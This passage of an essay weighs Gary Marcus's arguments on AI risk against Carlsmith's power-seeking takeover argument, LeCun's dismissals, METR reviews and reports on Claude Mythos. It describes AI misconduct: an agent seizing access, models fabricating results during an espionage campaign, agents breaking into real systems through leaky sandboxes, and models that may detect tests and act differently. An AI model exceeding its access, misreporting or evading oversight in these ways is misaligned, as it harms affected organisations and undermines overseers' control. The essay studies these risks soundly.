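People were slow to catch the error as well. Information Age reports that OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, and emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September. The agency didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. Marcus's warning about giving unreliable systems too much access fits this part of the story well, although the agent took the access itself.

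### Do errors hold attackers back?

When someone deliberately uses AI to attack computers, the model's mistakes should hinder the attack, and some evidence suggests they do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign. Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made up results, so the hackers had to check its work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

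Unreliability is a smaller obstacle for a hacker than for a doctor or a lawyer. A patient may not discover that an AI's advice was wrong until it has hurt them, but a hacker can often find out quickly whether a stolen password works. If it doesn't, he has lost a little time. Made-up results make an attack slower and more expensive, but they don't necessarily stop it.

A year later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not as new in kind, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This is roughly what one would expect if AI has made it cheap to keep trying until a poorly protected target gives way. But models also became much more capable during that year, and the two reports don't show how much of the rise came from better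 models and how much from cheaper attempts.

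## Which arguments for AI risk need highly capable systems?

Some harms grow mainly because more people use a model, while others become possible only when the model gets better. An AI takeover is the clearest example of a harm that needs a very capable system. Marcus's critics would have a good case if he saw a danger of takeover in today's LLMs.

### Loss of control

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, breaks the takeover argument into six claims about the world by 2070:

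1. People can afford to build AI systems that are advanced, make plans and are strategically aware.
2. They have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause something like $1 trillion of damage or more.
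5. Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each claim assumes the ones before it, so the whole argument depends on there being a capable system. Carlsmith calls a system advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion, and can do them almost entirely by itself. It plans if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is accurate enough to predict what the system would gain from more power, or what would happen if people tried to turn it off. These conditions require less than AGI, and a system could meet them while being bad at many things.

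Carlsmith gave the first claim a probability of about 65% and all six together about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the combined probability to more than 10%.

Carlsmith also explains why he focuses on systems that seek power. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup. Similarly, a system that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm with the power it already has, but it won't resist when people take that power away. Carlsmith finds it hard to see why people would fail to do so before the harm became existential.

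Marcus mostly worries about power that people give to AI, while Carlsmith worries about power that AI takes. People can foolishly give power to an incompetent system, but a system needs a lot of ability to take power from people who are trying to stop it. It also needs to be reliable, because a takeover would presumably have many steps and a failed attempt would put everyone on guard.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, accepts that a takeover would need a smart system and concludes that there is little to fear. TechSpot reported that when a newspaper asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S." His opinion of LLMs is about as low as Marcus's. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "AI sucks" and that systems which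 manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart".

LeCun held much the same position in Seoul on 12 October 2026, when he said that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity. The Korean news report 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also reports that he does not expect a system with superhuman powers to appear suddenly, because AI improves gradually across many fields.

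LeCun may well be right about current systems, but Carlsmith was forecasting what people might build over half a century. Gradual progress doesn't refute Carlsmith either, since he says he puts less weight than others do on a very rapid jump in capabilities. LeCun also founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop the kind of AI he thinks LLMs will never become, and if he succeeds, the limits of LLMs will no longer justify his confidence.

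METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gives some support to his view of the present. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing.

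So even people whose job is to look for dangerous AI were relying largely on AI not being capable enough yet. That protection weakens as models improve. In November, after a second review with much more access, METR again found in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

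The limits METR found were partly limits of reliability. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a separate research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Marcus's complaint that LLMs can't be trusted to get things right is therefore a reason to worry less about loss of control, at least for now.

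### Misuse and the case of Claude Mythos

Some criminals and propagandists need a capable model, though not one that can outwit humanity. Almost any recent LLM can write spam. Finding a flaw in software that skilled people have spent years checking takes far more ability, and so does helping somebody make a biological weapon.

Marcus's 2023 post on mediocre AI doesn't separate the harms a mediocre model could cause from those that need a better one. He suggests that terrorists using LLMs, perhaps along with mass propaganda, could bring about nuclear war or spread pathogens worse than covid-19. A mediocre model could write the propaganda, but the pathogen, like Aaronson's supervirus, needs a much better one. By October 2026 the worry about pathogens was more practical. In a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning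 results in bio uplift trials", which test how much a model helps people with dangerous biology, and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. Amodei was defending his company's record, but the danger he describes comes from models that know too much biology.

Claude Mythos is a good test of what Marcus thinks about capability. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and said it was too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The next day Marcus told his readers not to panic. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he objected that the testers had made the task easier by turning off "sandboxing", which confines a program so that it can't damage the rest of a computer. He added that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could already do a fair amount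 of the same work in a simplified set-up. He also thought Mythos was only "incrementally better" than other recent models.

I don't think Marcus is being inconsistent, though critics could fairly ask why that last point should matter to someone who thinks power counts for more than intelligence. If a mediocre model is dangerous because of its access to the world, a slightly better one with the same access is at least as dangerous. But the danger Anthropic described was that Mythos could break into systems that other models couldn't, and that depends on how good the model is. Marcus also never said that Mythos was harmless, and he called the demonstration "definitely proof of concept" that regulation and technical defences needed work.

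Marcus can't treat "the critical variable is not intelligence but power" as a general rule. He qualified the claim with "in many ways", and it needs that qualification.

Marcus makes his point about open-weight models sound reassuring, but it is much closer to his usual argument than to a reason for calm. If models that anyone can download could already do much of what Mythos did, Anthropic's announcement was less special, but the world was more dangerous, because nobody can recall those models or make them refuse harmful requests.

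Calling a system "incrementally better" doesn't settle much either, because a small improvement can matter a great deal, as in the 20-step task. Mythos 5 could solve new tasks, yet METR's results for it were consistent with progress continuing at roughly its usual pace.

In July Anthropic reported that the original Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and the designers withdrew the method the next day. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

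This makes Marcus's assessment in April look too dismissive of what the model could do at its best. It doesn't show he was wrong about the immediate threat, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the attack put no one's data at risk. Finding the weakness before a standard depended on it was good. The attack also doesn't prove that Mythos was a big leap, since an earlier model might have managed the same with enough time and help. But a tool that can find a flaw in a proposed standard might also find one in a system people already use, and $100,000 is very little for a government that wants to read another government's messages.

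By then Marcus had already declared himself vindicated. Anthropic began selling a Mythos model two months after the announcement. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus noted that the world had not ended and that a model once too dangerous to release had become safe enough to sell after Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on". He called this a routine of "scare, hype, release" and traced it to GPT-2 in 2019, when some of Anthropic's founders were at OpenAI.

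Marcus has a point about the incentives, since Anthropic's valuation jumped after the announcement. But two quiet months are weak evidence about a model that most people couldn't use, especially if danger depends on access, as Marcus argues. Guardrails, if they work, could also make it safe to sell a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. Marcus would be right to ask Anthropic for evidence that they work, but he gives no evidence that they fail.

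### Can mediocre AI cause a catastrophe?

Less capable systems can do serious harm, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks many such harms could add up to a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she calls the usual picture of a takeover the "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent machine escaping control, kills everyone or leaves humanity unable to recover. Her alternative is the "accumulative" hypothesis. Smaller disruptions build up and weaken the systems that hold society together, until an event that a healthier society could have survived causes a permanent collapse.

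Readers of Marcus would recognize the disruptions she has in mind: manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. None of them requires AGI. But her hypothesis needs other premises in place of Carlsmith's premise about highly capable systems. The harms have to make one another worse and build up faster than people can repair the damage. The collapse must also be permanent, which is probably the hardest premise to believe, since many societies have recovered from wars and epidemics.

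Carlsmith's question about why people wouldn't notice and correct the problem applies here too. Kasirzadeh can answer that the harms she describes could damage the institutions people use to notice and correct problems. In a country where nobody trusts the news, the courts or the government's figures, people will struggle to agree that AI is to blame, let alone on what to do about it. That is a good reason to expect a slow recovery, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible.

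A piece of fiction posted online describes how mediocre AI could lead to nuclear war, though its author thinks the scenario very unlikely. A company replaces its architects with a chatbot. The buildings are terrible but cheap, investors cover the losses, and other industries copy the idea. Governments and companies then get rid of the experts who would have caught the machines' mistakes, including most air traffic controllers. Finally, somebody connects an AI warning system to nuclear weapons after it has performed well in more than a million hours of simulations, and the system mistakes escaped balloons for missiles.

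The author argues that this scenario requires far less capable AI than most doomsday stories do, and that it could happen even if the AI was trying to help. That seems right, but the AI in the scenario is only as destructive as the missiles that people connect to it. The unlikely assumptions are now about people rather than the AI's abilities. People have to keep trusting AI through years of obvious failures, and a small group of rich people has to be powerful enough to hold off the backlash. The author doubts that either the trust or the power would extend that far.

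Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more optimistic about what people will do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate capability from power much as Marcus does. They argue that a more capable system doesn't automatically gain more power over the world, because people and institutions decide how far to let it act without supervision. They expect AI to spread slowly in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, and they think a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would usually fail in some minor job long before anyone trusted it with an important one.

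Marcus could accept nearly all of this and still be alarmed. He and the Princeton authors agree that people control how much power AI gets, but disagree about how careful those people will be. The evidence is mixed. Some firms have rehired staff after trusting AI too much, while the Pentagon fought to remove a supplier's limits on autonomous weapons.

Serious harm from accidents or slow damage therefore requires little more than a mediocre system and careless users. Catastrophe requires more, such as a system with access to nuclear weapons or a society that can no longer recover. Marcus seems to recognize this, since he says in the 2023 post that humans might not "literally" be wiped from the earth but that things could still "get very bad indeed".

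### The dress rehearsal

Marcus also has an argument about systems that don't exist yet. In 2023 he wrote that people should treat LLMs as a dress rehearsal for future AI that might be even harder to control. He made the same point to Axios in December 2025, complaining that LLMs hallucinate even when told not to and that "we need a much stronger solution to the alignment problem". The argument is that we should not expect to control strong systems if nobody can control weak ones.

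Marcus can call today's AI stupid and still worry about losing control of AI, because his worry is about later, more capable systems. That worry depends on such systems being built, so someone who thought that AI would never get much better could dismiss it.

The technical version of the argument fits poorly with Marcus's other views. He says LLMs are hard to align partly because they lack world models, or internal representations of how things work, and he expects AGI to come from a different approach. If the problem comes from the design of LLMs, we can infer little from it about a system with a different design. An AGI that understood its instructions might follow them better, or it might understand them perfectly and do something else. The second possibility is closer to what Carlsmith fears, and dealing with LLMs that fail from confusion is poor preparation for it.

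Marcus has a stronger case if the rehearsal is for the people, because companies and governments will still be there, with the same habits, when the technology changes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left them online. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. A much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

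LeCun thinks incidents like these are no cause for concern. Asked about the recent run of rogue AI agents, including OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July, he said that the agents did what people had asked and that the "sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes him as calling the incidents "totally preventable". They probably were, but the companies didn't prevent them. If well-funded laboratories can't keep a test computer off the internet, there is reason to worry about how they will handle a system that is trying to get out.

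A few incidents support only limited conclusions, though. Companies can fix an insecure sandbox, and an embarrassing failure with a weak system is one of the better ways to learn how. The people who run the next test may be more careful because of this one.

If Anthropic had contained every model perfectly and the models had always followed instructions, that success would prove less than failures would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its own limitations that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may detect tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that can distinguish a test from real use could behave well in every test but not in real use.
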